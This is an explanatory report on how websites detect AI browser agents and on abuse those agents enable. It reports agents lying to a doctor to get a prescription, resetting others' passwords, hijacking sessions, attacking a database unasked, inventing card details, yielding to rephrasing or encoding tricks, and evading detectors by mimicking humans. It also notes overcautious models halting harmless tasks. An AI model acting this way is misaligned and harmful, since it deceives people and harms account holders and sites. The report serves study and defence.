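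TLS and related connection details gave an accuracy of 0.767, compared with 0.454 in the honeysite study. The difference is probably due partly to using 36 connection features instead of one JA4 code, and partly to including crawlers, which the classifier recognised every time. The headers that a browser sends with each request, such as its name and preferred language, gave 0.820. Excluding the crawlers from the same results lowers the accuracy to about 0.67 for TLS and 0.74 for headers.

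The classifier never identified the Gemini agent from TLS or headers alone, because the agent's connections looked almost identical to those of the Claude and ChatGPT agents. Kang and colleagues suggest that the three may share infrastructure. A simpler explanation is that developers using the Claude and Gemini models supply the browser themselves, so the agents may have been running very similar copies of Chrome. Only typing, scrolling and mouse movement let the classifier tell all the agents apart, with an accuracy of 1.000.

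The Claude agent in this study was easy to recognise as a bot because all its requests identified the browser as "headless" Chrome, which runs without a visible window. In the honeysite study, Claude for Chrome looked much like its user's browser. Detection therefore depends at least as much on how someone sets up an agent as on which company's model it uses.

The second study also supports the idea that contradictions can expose agents, even without a stealth mode. In 93% of AutoGen's requests, two headers gave conflicting information about which browser was in use. In 89% of Browser Use's requests, the headers described a kind of request that a real browser wouldn't make.

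Its human baseline is better in that it includes thirty different people, but they all used one author's laptop so that the server wouldn't record their own addresses. When the classifier recognised people from their TLS details, it may have been recognising the laptop. The researchers partly tested this by removing features that could depend on the machine or network. The F1 score for recognising people from TLS, which counts both misses and false alarms, fell from 0.966 to 0.836.

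Kang and colleagues didn't test screen size, fonts and similar browser attributes, so their results can't confirm the 0.931 from the honeysites. They also didn't train the classifier on one version of an agent and test it on the next. After three requests, the combined evidence gave an F1 score of just over 60%. A site might use it that early to decide which visitors to check further, but the score is too low for blocking people outright.

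### Looking for the proxy instead

A site can also look for signs that someone is relaying the connection. Opening a secure web page takes two handshakes, one to set up the basic connection (TCP) and one to set up the encryption. With a residential proxy, the household's device completes the first handshake with the site, but the customer's own software completes the second.

Suppose the agent's browser is in Virginia, the exit node is in Manchester and the airline's server is in London. The exit node might reply to the server in 10 milliseconds and the browser in 100 (both figures are invented). If the traveller were browsing from home in Manchester, both replies would take about the same time.

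In *BADPASS*, Chiapponi, Dacier and colleagues tested this idea for four months with 22 computers around the world and four commercial proxy services. They confirmed that the services relay the encrypted session without decrypting it, and found that the timing gap was large enough to use. In *Residential Proxy Detection*, Barnes and Vezich Tamayo repeated the measurement with IPRoyal and servers in five regions. The median gap was about 4 milliseconds for direct connections and 246 to 265 milliseconds for proxied ones.

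*CalcuLatency* (Ramesh, Winter and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of round-trip time, mostly for people using virtual private networks (VPNs). It treated a gap of more than 50 milliseconds as a sign of a distant proxy, which wrongly flagged 2 of 210 direct connections (0.95%) and missed 2.9% of distant proxies. The method is weaker when the proxy is close to its user. In the part of the test that used volunteers from around the world, 36.1% of VPN measurements fell below the threshold, most of them for this reason. An American cloud browser using an American home connection might therefore be harder to catch than one using a home connection in Manchester, although the gaps that Barnes and Vezich Tamayo measured leave a wide margin for detection.

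*Beyond RTT* (Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent figures, based on traffic through EarnApp, Bright Data's app for sharing a connection. Its website-side classifier caught 98.2% of proxied connections and wrongly flagged 0.2% of direct ones. In the main test, 98.8% of the connections it flagged were proxied. With only 10 proxied connections among 2,000 direct ones, it caught all 10 but also wrongly flagged about four direct connections, so only 71% of its flags were correct.

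The classifier may do worse on a real website. The researchers captured the traffic on the device running EarnApp, not at the websites it visited, where delays would vary more. The proxied connections also came from Bright Data's customers, while the direct ones came from the researchers' own browsing script. The classifier could therefore have picked up differences in browsing activity as well as the effect of the proxy.

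Timing evidence can also disappear if proxy companies change their software. Huang and colleagues trained several classifiers to recognise proxied traffic. In tests by Ali and colleagues, the strongest classifier, which uses up to 64 packets of a connection, caught 99% of proxied connections, but only 8% after Ali's team simulated a simple change to the proxy's timing. Ali's team hadn't seen proxy companies use sophisticated countermeasures of this kind, probably because few defenders had given the companies a reason to.

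A household's broadband company can see the device's connection to the proxy company's gateway, which the airline cannot. That connection lasts a long time and uploads a lot of data, which is hard to hide without making the service worse. Ali and colleagues detected 98.1% of EarnApp's gateway connections this way, and 99.4% of the connections they flagged were correct. A broadband company could use such a test to warn a family whose television is relaying strangers' traffic.

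### What a household address hides and what it leaves

A residential proxy removes the hosting label and makes the visitor appear to be in the right country. It also makes the visitor harder to block. The airline can block a rented server with little risk of turning away customers, but a household's address may belong to one. Chiapponi and colleagues found that online companies are reluctant to block household addresses for that reason.

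The proxy doesn't change the TLS fingerprint or the browser's attributes, because the agent's own software still produces them. The classifier in the honeysite study recognised every cloud agent from address and TLS evidence together, including the two that used household connections. The proxy may also add evidence by creating a large timing gap, which a direct connection doesn't have. But a site can't tell from this gap whether an agent, a scraper or a person is using the proxy.

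An agent running in the traveller's own browser at home is much harder to recognise. Its internet address is genuine, it has an ordinary browser's TLS fingerprint, and no proxy adds a delay. The airline can examine only small differences in the browser and the agent's behaviour on the page. For a cloud agent behind a residential proxy, the airline could combine the timing gap with the browser's details. However, none of these timing studies used traffic from browser-operating agents, so nobody has measured how often that would work.

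## Does the way an agent types, scrolls and clicks give it away?

An agent that uses the traveller's own browser and home internet address may still behave differently from the traveller once the page has loaded. A script on the page can record when each key is pressed and released, how the page scrolls and where the mouse moves. Together these records form a behavioural fingerprint.

In May 2026 Wang and colleagues used such fingerprints to tell seven agents from people, and from one another, with almost no errors. But none of the agents was trying to look human, and the people were all students. Even a detector that is right 99% of the time could flag hundreds of real customers a day on a busy site.

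### Seven agents and 56 students

The researchers built a honeysite with three tasks. The first was to fill in the flight-booking form described earlier. The second was to search a shop for keyboards, filter the results to those under $50 and put the first three in the cart. The third was to read a forum thread about AI chatbots and post a summary of it as a reply.

The seven agents were Claude for Chrome, Comet, Browser Use, Skyvern, OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, and Manus, a cloud agent owned by Meta. Each made 1,000 attempts, split equally between the tasks. Fifty-six undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, producing 546 recorded sessions. Every visitor received a separate copy of the site at a random address, so the researchers knew who had produced each recording.

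From each session they calculated 50 measures of behaviour, such as the average time a key stayed down, and 418 measures of the browser.

### Typing, scrolling and mouse movement

The table shows how each visitor entered text, with average times in milliseconds.

| Visitor | How it entered text | Time a key stayed down | Gap before the next key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Typing | 97 | 120 |
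| Manus | Typing | 53 | 1.4 |
| Skyvern | Typing, but only the last 20 characters of a longer text | 11 | 9.5 |
| Browser Use | Typing | 10 | 5.3 |
| Claude for Chrome | Filling the box directly, or typing when told to | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| ChatGPT Agent | Pasting with a keyboard shortcut | – | – |
| Atlas and Comet | Pasting through the software | – | – |

At these speeds, a student would take 2.7 seconds to type "San Francisco" and Claude for Chrome about 0.02 seconds. The gaps between the students' keystrokes also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 79 milliseconds, compared with at most 1 millisecond for any agent that typed. Students often pressed the next key before releasing the last one.

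Some agents had their own odd habits. ChatGPT Agent pasted with Ctrl+V even when its browser identified the computer as a Mac, where the shortcut is Command+V. Skyvern repeatedly typed text, deleted all of it and typed something similar. It deleted text about as often as the students made corrections, so backspacing doesn't prove that a visitor is human.

Agents scrolled in jumps. Some, such as Skyvern and Manus, went straight to the element they needed in no measurable time, probably because they had located it in the page's code. Others moved down the page in short bursts, as an agent would if it had to look at a new screenshot each time. Students generally scrolled for longer and less predictably, but ChatGPT Agent scrolled further and for longer than the students did on average.

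Mouse movement showed the clearest difference. Each agent's pointer appeared at the button it clicked, with no path leading there, while the students' pointers left a continuous, curving trail. But in their June study, Kang and colleagues recorded the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents moving the pointer from one click to the next and typing text one character at a time.

### How well these differences identify an agent

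Wang and colleagues report their results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. Precision is the share of the classifier's identifications that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it identifies. With precision P and recall R, F1 = 2PR / (P + R). For example, if Comet made 180 visits and a classifier labels 100 visits as Comet's, 90 of them correctly, its precision is 0.9, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.64.

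The classifier labeled each visitor as one of the seven agents or a person. The researchers trained it on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest. They then trained it on two of the three tasks and tested it on the third.

| Evidence | All tasks in training | New task: forum | New task: flight booking | New task: shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser attributes | 0.82 | – | – | – |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
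| Both | 1.000 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Browser attributes were the least useful for telling the agents apart because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome produced identical fingerprints when they ran on the same Mac. Behaviour separated them easily, but only on tasks the detector had been trained on. An airline that trained a detector on its search page couldn't assume the detector would work on its refund form.

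Mistaking Atlas for Comet counts as an error in the 0.63 score, even though both are agents, so an airline that only wanted to separate agents from people might do better.

By contrast, the combined scores are probably too high. They held up on new tasks because a browser's attributes stay the same whatever its user is doing. But the local agents ran on the researchers' computers and the students used their own, so the classifier could partly rely on differences between the machines. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people and agents may well share fingerprints outside the study.

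The human sample was also small. When the classifier used both kinds of evidence, it made no errors on about 109 student sessions, a fifth of the total. By the rule of three (three divided by the number of sessions), its false alarm rate could still be nearly 3%.

The researchers tested how soon a site could act by using only the start of each recording, from the first five seconds up to the first three minutes. The combined score levelled off after about a minute, which is probably soon enough to stop a booking. The score based on behaviour alone took about three minutes to level off, by which time most agents had finished.

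### What existing defences miss

Wang and colleagues also switched on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots and sent all seven agents back to the honeysite. The controls fully blocked only Manus. Manus was on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so the controls probably detected it because it had identified itself. They also stopped some requests from Anthropic's, Perplexity's and OpenAI's servers, but those companies' agents still completed the tasks.

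The researchers' own classifier detected all seven agents. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had trained it on these same agents and weren't using it to decide whether to turn away customers.

Two months later, Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026) announced Precursor, a tool that does use behaviour. Throughout a visit, it records mouse movement, keyboard rhythm and whether the page is visible. Elmore and Wolters, in *Introducing Precursor*, argue that a bot can briefly pass for a person but will struggle to do so for a whole session. They give no detection or false alarm rates, so it's unclear how many of the seven agents Precursor would catch.

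Behavioural detectors can also miss agents if they were designed only for older bots. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) used sessions in which Claude controlled a Chrome browser to test four detectors that could label a session only "human" or "bot". Three of the detectors each labelled 30% to 39% of the agent sessions "human", while the fourth caught them all. Detectors the researchers trained with "agent" as a third label also caught every agent session.

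The detectors may have achieved that perfect score partly by learning to distinguish the tasks rather than who performed them. The human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while Claude filled in forms, read Wikipedia and dragged objects around a page.

### Identifying the model behind the agent

A site may be able to identify which language model is choosing an agent's actions. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the same 1,050 tasks, either answering questions from Wikipedia or finding products on Amazon. All the models used the same controlling software, so that differences in behaviour would come from the model. The researchers used a script to record clicks, key presses, scrolling and page changes, then tested whether a classifier could identify the model from 41 measures of this activity.

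Its average F1 was between 0.73 and 0.79 on the four sets of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. Some models were much easier to identify than others. F1 reached 0.97 for ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, while the lowest score was 0.45, for GLM-4.6V-Flash on one of the shopping sets. More capable models were no easier or harder to identify than less capable ones.

Pauses were the best clue, especially how long a model waited before its first action and how much its later pauses varied. Adding random delays made the classifier much worse, but retraining it on sessions with such delays restored most of its performance. The retrained classifier relied more on the model's actions, such as where it clicked and which keys it used.

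The fingerprint depends on the website and the controlling software as well as the model. A classifier trained on Wikipedia scored only 0.30 on Amazon, and one trained on Amazon scored 0.26 on Wikipedia. In a test with six of the models, changing the controlling software reduced the score to between 0.10 and 0.21, about the level of guessing. Training the classifier on both the original and the new software restored the score to at least 0.74.

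The classifier also needs a fairly long visit. Its average F1 was 0.27 after 10 recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. Each key press counts as an event, so an agent that types a lot reaches 100 much sooner than one that mostly clicks.

Even so, a determined site owner could run the popular models on the site and record their behavior. Lugoloobi and colleagues collected all their data in about three days, and access to the commercial models cost $2,890. Retraining the classifier took about three seconds. The models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the newest, but a site owner could repeat the process for each new release.

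An honest site could use the result to block a model that had caused trouble without blocking every agent. An attacker could use it to choose a prompt injection that works on that model and show ordinary content to everyone else. A security firm that inspected the page with a different model would find nothing wrong.

A hostile site could also give an expensive model pages that provoke long, pointless reasoning, which the agent's user would pay for. Lugoloobi and colleagues describe these attacks but didn't carry them out. Their method assumes the site already knows its visitor is an agent.

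### When most visitors are people

Suppose the airline's site has 100,000 sessions a day, and agents account for 2% of them. Its detector catches 99% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. (All of these figures are invented.)

The detector flags 1,980 of the 2,000 agent sessions and 980 of the 98,000 human sessions, so 33% of its 2,960 flags are on human sessions. It is 99% accurate for both groups, but human sessions outnumber agent sessions 49 to one, so even a 1% error rate produces many false flags.

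The result depends heavily on how common agents are, as the table shows for the same detector.

| Agents' share of sessions | Agents flagged | People flagged | Share of flags that are people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 198 | 998 | 83% |
| 2% | 1,980 | 980 | 33% |
| 10% | 9,900 | 900 | 8% |

The airline might want at most one flag in 100 to fall on a person. If agents make up 2% of sessions, the detector could then wrongly flag only 20 of the 98,000 human sessions, or about one in 4,900. To show that a detector is this reliable, researchers would need to test about 14,700 human sessions without a false alarm, based again on dividing three by the number of attempts.

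None of the published tests comes close. In Xu and Li (2026), *Proof-of-Agentness*, all four classifiers correctly identified every human visit, and the only mix-ups were between agents and simpler bots. But the test included just 24 human visits, made by four people. The researchers did keep these four people out of the training data, so the classifiers couldn't have learned their individual habits.

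### Who gets flagged by mistake?

False alarms will probably affect some of the airline's customers more than others. In Wang and colleagues' combined classifier, the most important clue was whether the visitor pasted any text, and the second was how much the mouse path curved. Many people paste a booking reference from an email, and people on phones have no mouse path.

People who use assistive technology may be at greater risk of being mistaken for an agent. Dictation software can enter a whole sentence into a box at once. Someone who can't use a mouse may move through the page with the keyboard, a switch or a screen reader, and activate a button without moving a pointer to it. A classifier trained on data from students could confuse this behavior with that of Claude for Chrome.

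Elmore and Wolters describe human mouse movement in terms of a pivoting wrist and a slight hand tremor, which assumes a hand on a mouse. They also give the example of checking that key presses happen only when a text box is active. But people who browse by keyboard press Tab and the arrow keys outside text boxes too. Cloudflare may allow for this, but Elmore and Wolters don't mention it.

None of these studies reports results for people who use assistive technology, so the size of the problem is unknown. The concern is inferred from how the detectors work. A site could start to measure the problem by inviting disabled customers to test a detector before it affects anyone's access.

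The harm also depends on what a site does after flagging a visitor. According to Cloudflare's *Precursor*, a site can choose a mode that only collects signals, or one in which suspicious behaviour can cancel a visitor's clearance and trigger another challenge during the same visit. An extra challenge is a nuisance for most people, but it could stop someone who has difficulty with challenges from completing their booking.

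Blocking an agent can shut out a disabled customer even when the detector has identified it correctly. If a traveller uses an agent because an airline's form doesn't work with a screen reader, blocking the agent blocks the traveller too.

### Recording everyone to find a few

A behavioural detector has to record people as well as agents to tell them apart. In the airline example, it records 49 human sessions for every agent session. CyberInsider's *Cloudflare expands behavioral tracking to fight AI bots, says user privacy protected* calls Precursor a significant expansion of monitoring, because participating sites can add its script to every page.

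Elmore and Wolters respond that Precursor records the rhythm of typing but not which keys a visitor presses. They add that Cloudflare keeps the behavioural signals inside its detection systems and doesn't connect them to accounts or lasting profiles. These limits are important, but visitors have to trust Cloudflare's account of them.

Typing rhythm and mouse movement can also distinguish one person from another, so the data isn't anonymous even if it leaves out the text. Kang and colleagues cite research by Crichton and colleagues on more than 150,000 people, in which browsing behaviour removed 78% to 85% of a person's anonymity within the first minute of a new session. The operator of a single site sees only part of someone's browsing, so they would probably learn less. A company whose script runs on many sites could learn more by combining the records.

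Sites may be able to discard most of the recording and keep a few summary numbers. Choudhary and colleagues caught every agent in their tests using only two measures of mouse activity, and 99.4% of the sessions they labelled as agents were agents, although those tests had the weakness described above.

### What if agents behave more like people?

Most of the differences Wang and colleagues found come from convenience. Pasting is faster than typing, and an agent has no reason to move a pointer slowly across the screen. Developers could change these behaviors, and sometimes a user can. When instructed to type its reply in the forum task, Claude for Chrome switched from filling the box directly to pressing keys, although it still typed far too fast for a person.

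An agent that imitates only one kind of human behaviour may still be detected. Choudhary and colleagues had automated sessions replay the mouse paths of real people, and their detectors caught every session. The software controlling the browser didn't produce all the signals that a physical mouse does. The researchers therefore attribute the detection to the automation software, not to signs of a language model. An agent that controlled its browser differently might not leave the same trace.

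The more recent *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura et al., 2026) found that an agent imitating both a normal browser and human behaviour passed every check tested, although the timing between its actions remained a possible clue.

An airline could respond by making its detector more sensitive, but that would also flag more people. If the false alarm rate in the earlier example rose from 1% to 3%, the detector would flag 2,940 people a day, more than the number of agents on the site.

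## What abuse do these agents make easier, and do they refuse it?

Some people want a browser-operating agent to cheat a website or another person, for example by opening fake accounts, posting false reviews or spending the loyalty points in a stolen airline account. In these cases the harmful request comes from the user, not from instructions planted on a page. Websites can't recognise every agent, so preventing this abuse depends largely on whether the model refuses.

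In tests from October 2025 and June 2026, most agents rarely refused abusive tasks. That doesn't necessarily lead to much more abuse, because criminals already have scripts that do some of these tasks for a fraction of a cent per attempt.

### What an agent adds to scripts and hired workers

Automated abuse was big business before language models. Dai's *How Residential Proxies and CAPTCHA-Solving Services Become Agents of Abuse* describes bots that try stolen passwords, buy up limited-edition trainers and reserve scarce appointments. In one case, operators used bots to take every available slot on a booking site for Israeli government services, then resold the slots for more than $100 each. Dai also cites an estimate from Veriff that account takeovers cost businesses as much as $11.4 billion a year. Veriff sells identity checks, so its estimate is best treated as rough.

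A hired worker can handle almost any web page but must be paid. An agent can also handle pages that would defeat a script, write text to fit them and keep going through a long task. The table applies this comparison to the main kinds of abuse. Its last two columns are inferences from how scripts and agents work.

| Abuse | Who loses | What an agent adds | What it doesn't add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | Sites, and the people those accounts deceive | Copes with new sign-up forms and writes a believable profile | A phone number or identity document |
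| Testing stolen cards and passwords | Cardholders, banks and shops | Very little | Speed or a lower price |
| Account takeover | The account's owner, and companies that refund them | Finds what is valuable in an unfamiliar account and writes to support staff | The password, or a code sent to the owner's phone |
| Hoarding tickets and stock | Fans and shoppers, who pay resale prices | Can watch many differently built shops | Speed in a sale that ends within minutes |
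| Advertising fraud | Advertisers, who pay for views by nobody | More varied browsing | A low enough cost, if each view earns very little |
| Fake reviews | Shoppers and honest sellers | Text that fits each product | An account with a real purchase history |
| Contaminated surveys | Researchers, and anyone who relies on polls | Consistent answers from an invented person | Membership of the survey panel |

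These agents probably help least with password testing. Criminals take usernames and passwords from data leaks and try them on other sites, because many people reuse passwords. Each attempt involves filling in the same short form, so a script can do it without understanding the page. An agent could be more useful once a login works. An airline account may hold loyalty points or a saved card, for example, but every airline arranges its pages differently. A criminal would need a separate script for each airline, whereas one agent could navigate all of their sites.

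Fraudsters with agents still need real people for some jobs. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined a marketplace where AI agents and their operators hire humans for small tasks. One advertisement sought up to 100 workers and offered $12 to $15 for creating a Gmail account and registering it with Google Voice, a phone service. Another offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform. The advertisements don't show how many accounts workers delivered, but they suggest that fraudsters still have to pay people to get past phone or identity checks.

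A household internet address helps a script with some of these abuses as much as it helps an agent. Dai explains that fraud systems may trust a card payment more if it comes from the cardholder's own city, and proxy customers can often choose which city their address is in.

### hCaptcha's 20 scenarios

hCaptcha's *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025) drew attention to the problem. In October 2025, hCaptcha tested five agents on 20 common kinds of abuse, such as opening multiple accounts, testing cards and impersonating a customer to support staff. Testers first asked in plain English. If the agent refused, they rephrased the request, then tried simple tricks such as encoding it. They left out scenarios that didn't apply to a particular agent.

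| Agent | Scenarios counted | Completed | Refused | Held back by a missing feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | 19 | 16 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Computer Use | 18 | 18 | 0 | 3 |
| Gemini Computer Use | 16 | 14 | 0 | 3 |
| Manus | 18 | 18 | 0 | 4 |
| Comet | 18 | 15 | 2 | 3 |

By these figures, the agents completed 81 of 89 cases and refused two. The exact completion rate is doubtful, though, because the categories overlap. Claude is said to have completed all 18 of its scenarios, but also to have been unable to finish three of them because of a missing feature.

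The "refused" column also includes only refusals that lasted. hCaptcha recorded another 15 cases, five each for Atlas, Gemini and Comet, in which an agent refused at first but complied after one or more further attempts. Those three agents had some safeguards, but the safeguards were easy to overcome.

Some of the failures were serious. Atlas reset another person's password after the tester claimed to have permission. Claude and Manus each got into an account by loading someone's session data into the browser. Comet declined to do that, but in another scenario it attacked a site's database without being asked. Atlas, Gemini and Comet made up a card's missing expiry date and security code. Other failures were trivial, such as Manus typing swear words into a complaint form.

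The password resets also show why it is hard to know when to refuse. One tester asked Claude to reset the password for "my friend's email". A thief could use the same words as someone helping a friend or parent with their account. hCaptcha doesn't report testing honest versions of its requests, so its test can't show how many legitimate users a stricter agent would turn away. It also doesn't report how many times it ran each scenario.

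hCaptcha sells websites protection against bots and AI agents, and its report ends by recommending its own product. That is a reason to want confirmation from someone else, especially as all five agents have changed since.

### Refusals in 2026

*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat of the test, but it used phones instead of browsers. The study gave nine models harmful instructions for 27 commercial apps. It checked whether each model refused 1,381 instructions at the first step, then had five of the models attempt 50 tasks on a real phone. A person had to approve every action and blocked the final harmful one, such as sending a message. The table shows the results for those five models.

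| Model | Refused at the first step | Refused on the phone | Completed on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.9% | 76% | 6% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro (ByteDance) | 7.5% | 20% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4% | 14% | 86% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B (open) | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| AutoGLM-Phone (open) | 0% | 0% | 96% |

GPT-5.4's results show that refusal training can work. Most of the other models refused mainly when the wording itself was abusive. At the first step, Gemini refused 7.2% of harassment tasks but only 1.4% of fraud tasks. Sending a fraudulent message takes the same taps as sending an honest one, and the instruction may look just as ordinary.

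These rates depend on what counts as misuse, which the researchers based on six laws and regulations. One category, with 11.6% of the original cases, includes flaunting wealth and arguing against marriage. Many people elsewhere wouldn't want an agent to refuse those requests. That objection doesn't apply to the fraud tasks, which most of the models also accepted.

In separate trials, the researchers asked commercial models to buy products that are dangerous in combination. When one item required a prescription, Claude Opus 4.8 invented a diagnosis, obtained a prescription from an online doctor and paid for the order, although nobody had told it to lie. A simple script would have stopped at the unexpected form. GPT-5.4 also completed a dangerous purchase, despite refusing three quarters of the 50 phone tasks, so a high average refusal rate does not guarantee that a model will refuse the worst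 requests.

The models could often identify a task as harmful. When Sun and colleagues asked them to judge 144 of the tasks instead of carrying them out, GPT-5.4 labeled 96.5% harmful and Qwen3.5-Plus 93.1%. But when told to carry out tasks, Qwen3.5-Plus refused only 2.2% of instructions at the first step. The researchers suggest that models learn to refuse mostly in question-and-answer conversations, and that this training may not carry over fully to operating a device.

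However, a model that refused every request it classified as harmful would also refuse some harmless ones. GPT-5.4 classified 9% of a set of harmless tasks as harmful.

*SEAM* (2026), a test from November, covers newer models and uses tasks in which the agent could discover the harm only from what appeared on the screen. The open-weight and flagship models in its main comparison carried out the harmful action in 70.9% to 91.6% of tasks without extended reasoning, and in 17.5% to 51.9% with it. When the user's instruction included one sentence describing the hazard, which a dishonest user would presumably leave out, the rate fell to between 1.1% and 22.0% for every general-purpose model.

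*SEAM* also included a harmless version of each task, which makes some low scores less impressive. Claude Opus 5 stopped on 23.8% to 32.5% of the harmless tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol, at a high reasoning setting, carried out the harm only 0.2% of the time, but in 93% of runs it was stuck in a loop until it ran out of steps.

Anthropic reports that its own model, Claude Mythos 5.1, refused malicious computer-use requests about as often as the company's other recent models. This suggests that the newer model is no more willing to help with them, but the comparison doesn't show how often it refuses.

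Better refusals in commercial models also wouldn't prevent abuse with open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The developer can't monitor requests made there or add safeguards later. Three of the small open models in the phone test didn't refuse a single instruction.

### What threat reports show

Developers also publish accounts of the misuse they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud their users.

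Two of the operations used large numbers of fake accounts. According to 24tv.ua's *Звіт Anthropic про зловживання Claude*, a Ukrainian summary of the report, a company in France had 250 accounts on X and 70 fake news sites, for which it generated 8,913 articles in 20 languages. A Turkish company used more than 1,000 fake accounts in Malaysia. The summary doesn't say that agents operated any of these accounts through a browser, so a person or an ordinary script could have posted what the model wrote.

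The agents in the hacking cases worked more independently, but on different tasks. Hindustan Times' *Phishing, weapons and spying* describes an attack on a software provider in which hackers took data belonging to around 200 of its customers. Anthropic said AI agents had done nearly all of the work. The case is good evidence that criminals trust agents with long tasks, but it is of little use for judging agents that fill in forms and click through shops.

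These cases therefore don't show whether criminals are using browser-operating agents for the abuses in the table. Anthropic chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones, and a shop that loses money to a fake customer may never find out what software was involved.

### Can an agent take surveys unnoticed?

Paid surveys are a useful place to look for abuse by agents because each survey involves reading, answering and clicking, and pays a small sum. Westwood built an AI respondent to test whether the usual checks would catch it (*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, 2025).

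For each survey, the program generated a fictional person with an age, income, education, home state and political party. It gave this description to OpenAI's o4-mini model along with the person's earlier answers, so that later answers would be consistent. It failed only 10 of 6,000 trials of 20 kinds of attention check, which are questions that catch people who aren't reading properly. Westwood also set tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. The program declined these 97.7% of the time, as if it couldn't do them.

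A few fake respondents could change which candidate leads the polls in a close election. Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents, and found that between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough.

The program could operate a survey page with simulated typing and mouse movement, but to save time Westwood generated most of the answers without using this feature. The 99.8% pass rate is therefore strong evidence that a model can write convincing answers, but much weaker evidence that an agent can get past a survey company's other defences.

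Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection in *Reply to Westwood*. Completing a survey from a link it is given doesn't show that an agent can join a panel, build up a credible history and keep taking part unnoticed. Panel companies can compare devices, locations and behaviour across many surveys. Westwood had acknowledged that an attacker would need accounts and the luck to receive the right survey.

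The reply also criticises Westwood for withholding code. Westwood published the code for generating and analysing answers but held back the scripts that enter them into surveys, to prevent misuse. The journal that published the original study rejected the reply in May 2026. One of the reply's authors works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise the company, but their point about panels is still sound.

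### How many survey answers come from agents?

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested actual survey panels with five checks that agents often failed and people rarely did. They first tried the checks on 211 people who took the survey in person, and 2.4% failed at least one. The failure rate was 6.0% on Prolific, between 8.6% and 19.6% on five other platforms, and 41.0% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where people do small online jobs.

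Some of those who failed were probably people who looked up or pasted an answer, so the rates don't measure how many were agents. Prolific's rate did not differ significantly from that of the people tested in person.

The suspicious answers could still distort a result. The survey asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, and MTurk participants gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 among the people tested in person. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed a check, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

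A study funded by Prolific found fewer problems. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and around 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. The flagged answers were poor, whereas chatbots that took the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure, so Andrew Gordon, the lead author, suspects older kinds of scripts rather than chatbots. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outside researchers examine the tool. The study used only participants with high approval ratings, which may partly explain why its MTurk figure is so much lower.

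People paid to fill in surveys were contaminating the data long before agents could. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that a researcher named Litman traced apparent bots to people in other countries who filled in surveys for money, often with little English. Removing them isn't simple. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents* (2026) found that matching respondents to a list of registered voters made a poll less accurate because it also removed genuine respondents.

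### What each method costs

Scripts are by far the cheapest way to repeat the same action. Dai cites an estimate from the security company F5 that 100,000 account takeover attempts cost less than $200, or 0.2 cents each. In the phone test, model use cost between 1.4 cents per task for Qwen3.5-Plus and 21.5 cents for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so 100,000 tasks would cost between $1,410 and $21,500.

The phone figures may be a little high. Each is the cost of 30 steps, the most the researchers allowed, and many runs probably finished sooner. Web tasks can cost far more. Browser Use paid nearly $6 per task to run Claude Fable 5.

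| Method | Job | Cost for each |
|---|---|---|
| Script | One attempt at account takeover | Less than $0.002 |
| Small open model on the user's own computer | One phone task | Electricity and wear on the computer |
| Commercial model | One phone task | $0.0375 to $0.215 |
| Westwood's program | One survey | About $0.05 |
| Agent built to beat a known set of survey checks | One survey | $6.23 |
| Person | The same survey | $1 |
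| Person | A Gmail account registered with Google Voice | $12 to $15 |
| Person | A verified financial account | $150 |

At the 2023 prices that Huang and colleagues recorded, $1 to $7 per gigabyte, a residential proxy would add 5 to 35 cents to the cost of a 50-megabyte task. Even at today's lower prices, bandwidth could cost as much as running the model. A script that sends only the necessary requests uses much less data than an agent that loads every page in full.

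Whether a person is cheaper than an agent depends on the person's wage. Sun and colleagues took an average of 78 seconds to do each phone task by hand. At that speed, a person would be cheaper than Gemini 3.1 Pro if paid less than about $9.90 an hour, and cheaper than Seed-2.0-Pro only if paid less than $1.73. The commercial models were slower, taking 204 to 320 seconds, while GUI-Owl took 58 seconds on a single consumer graphics card.

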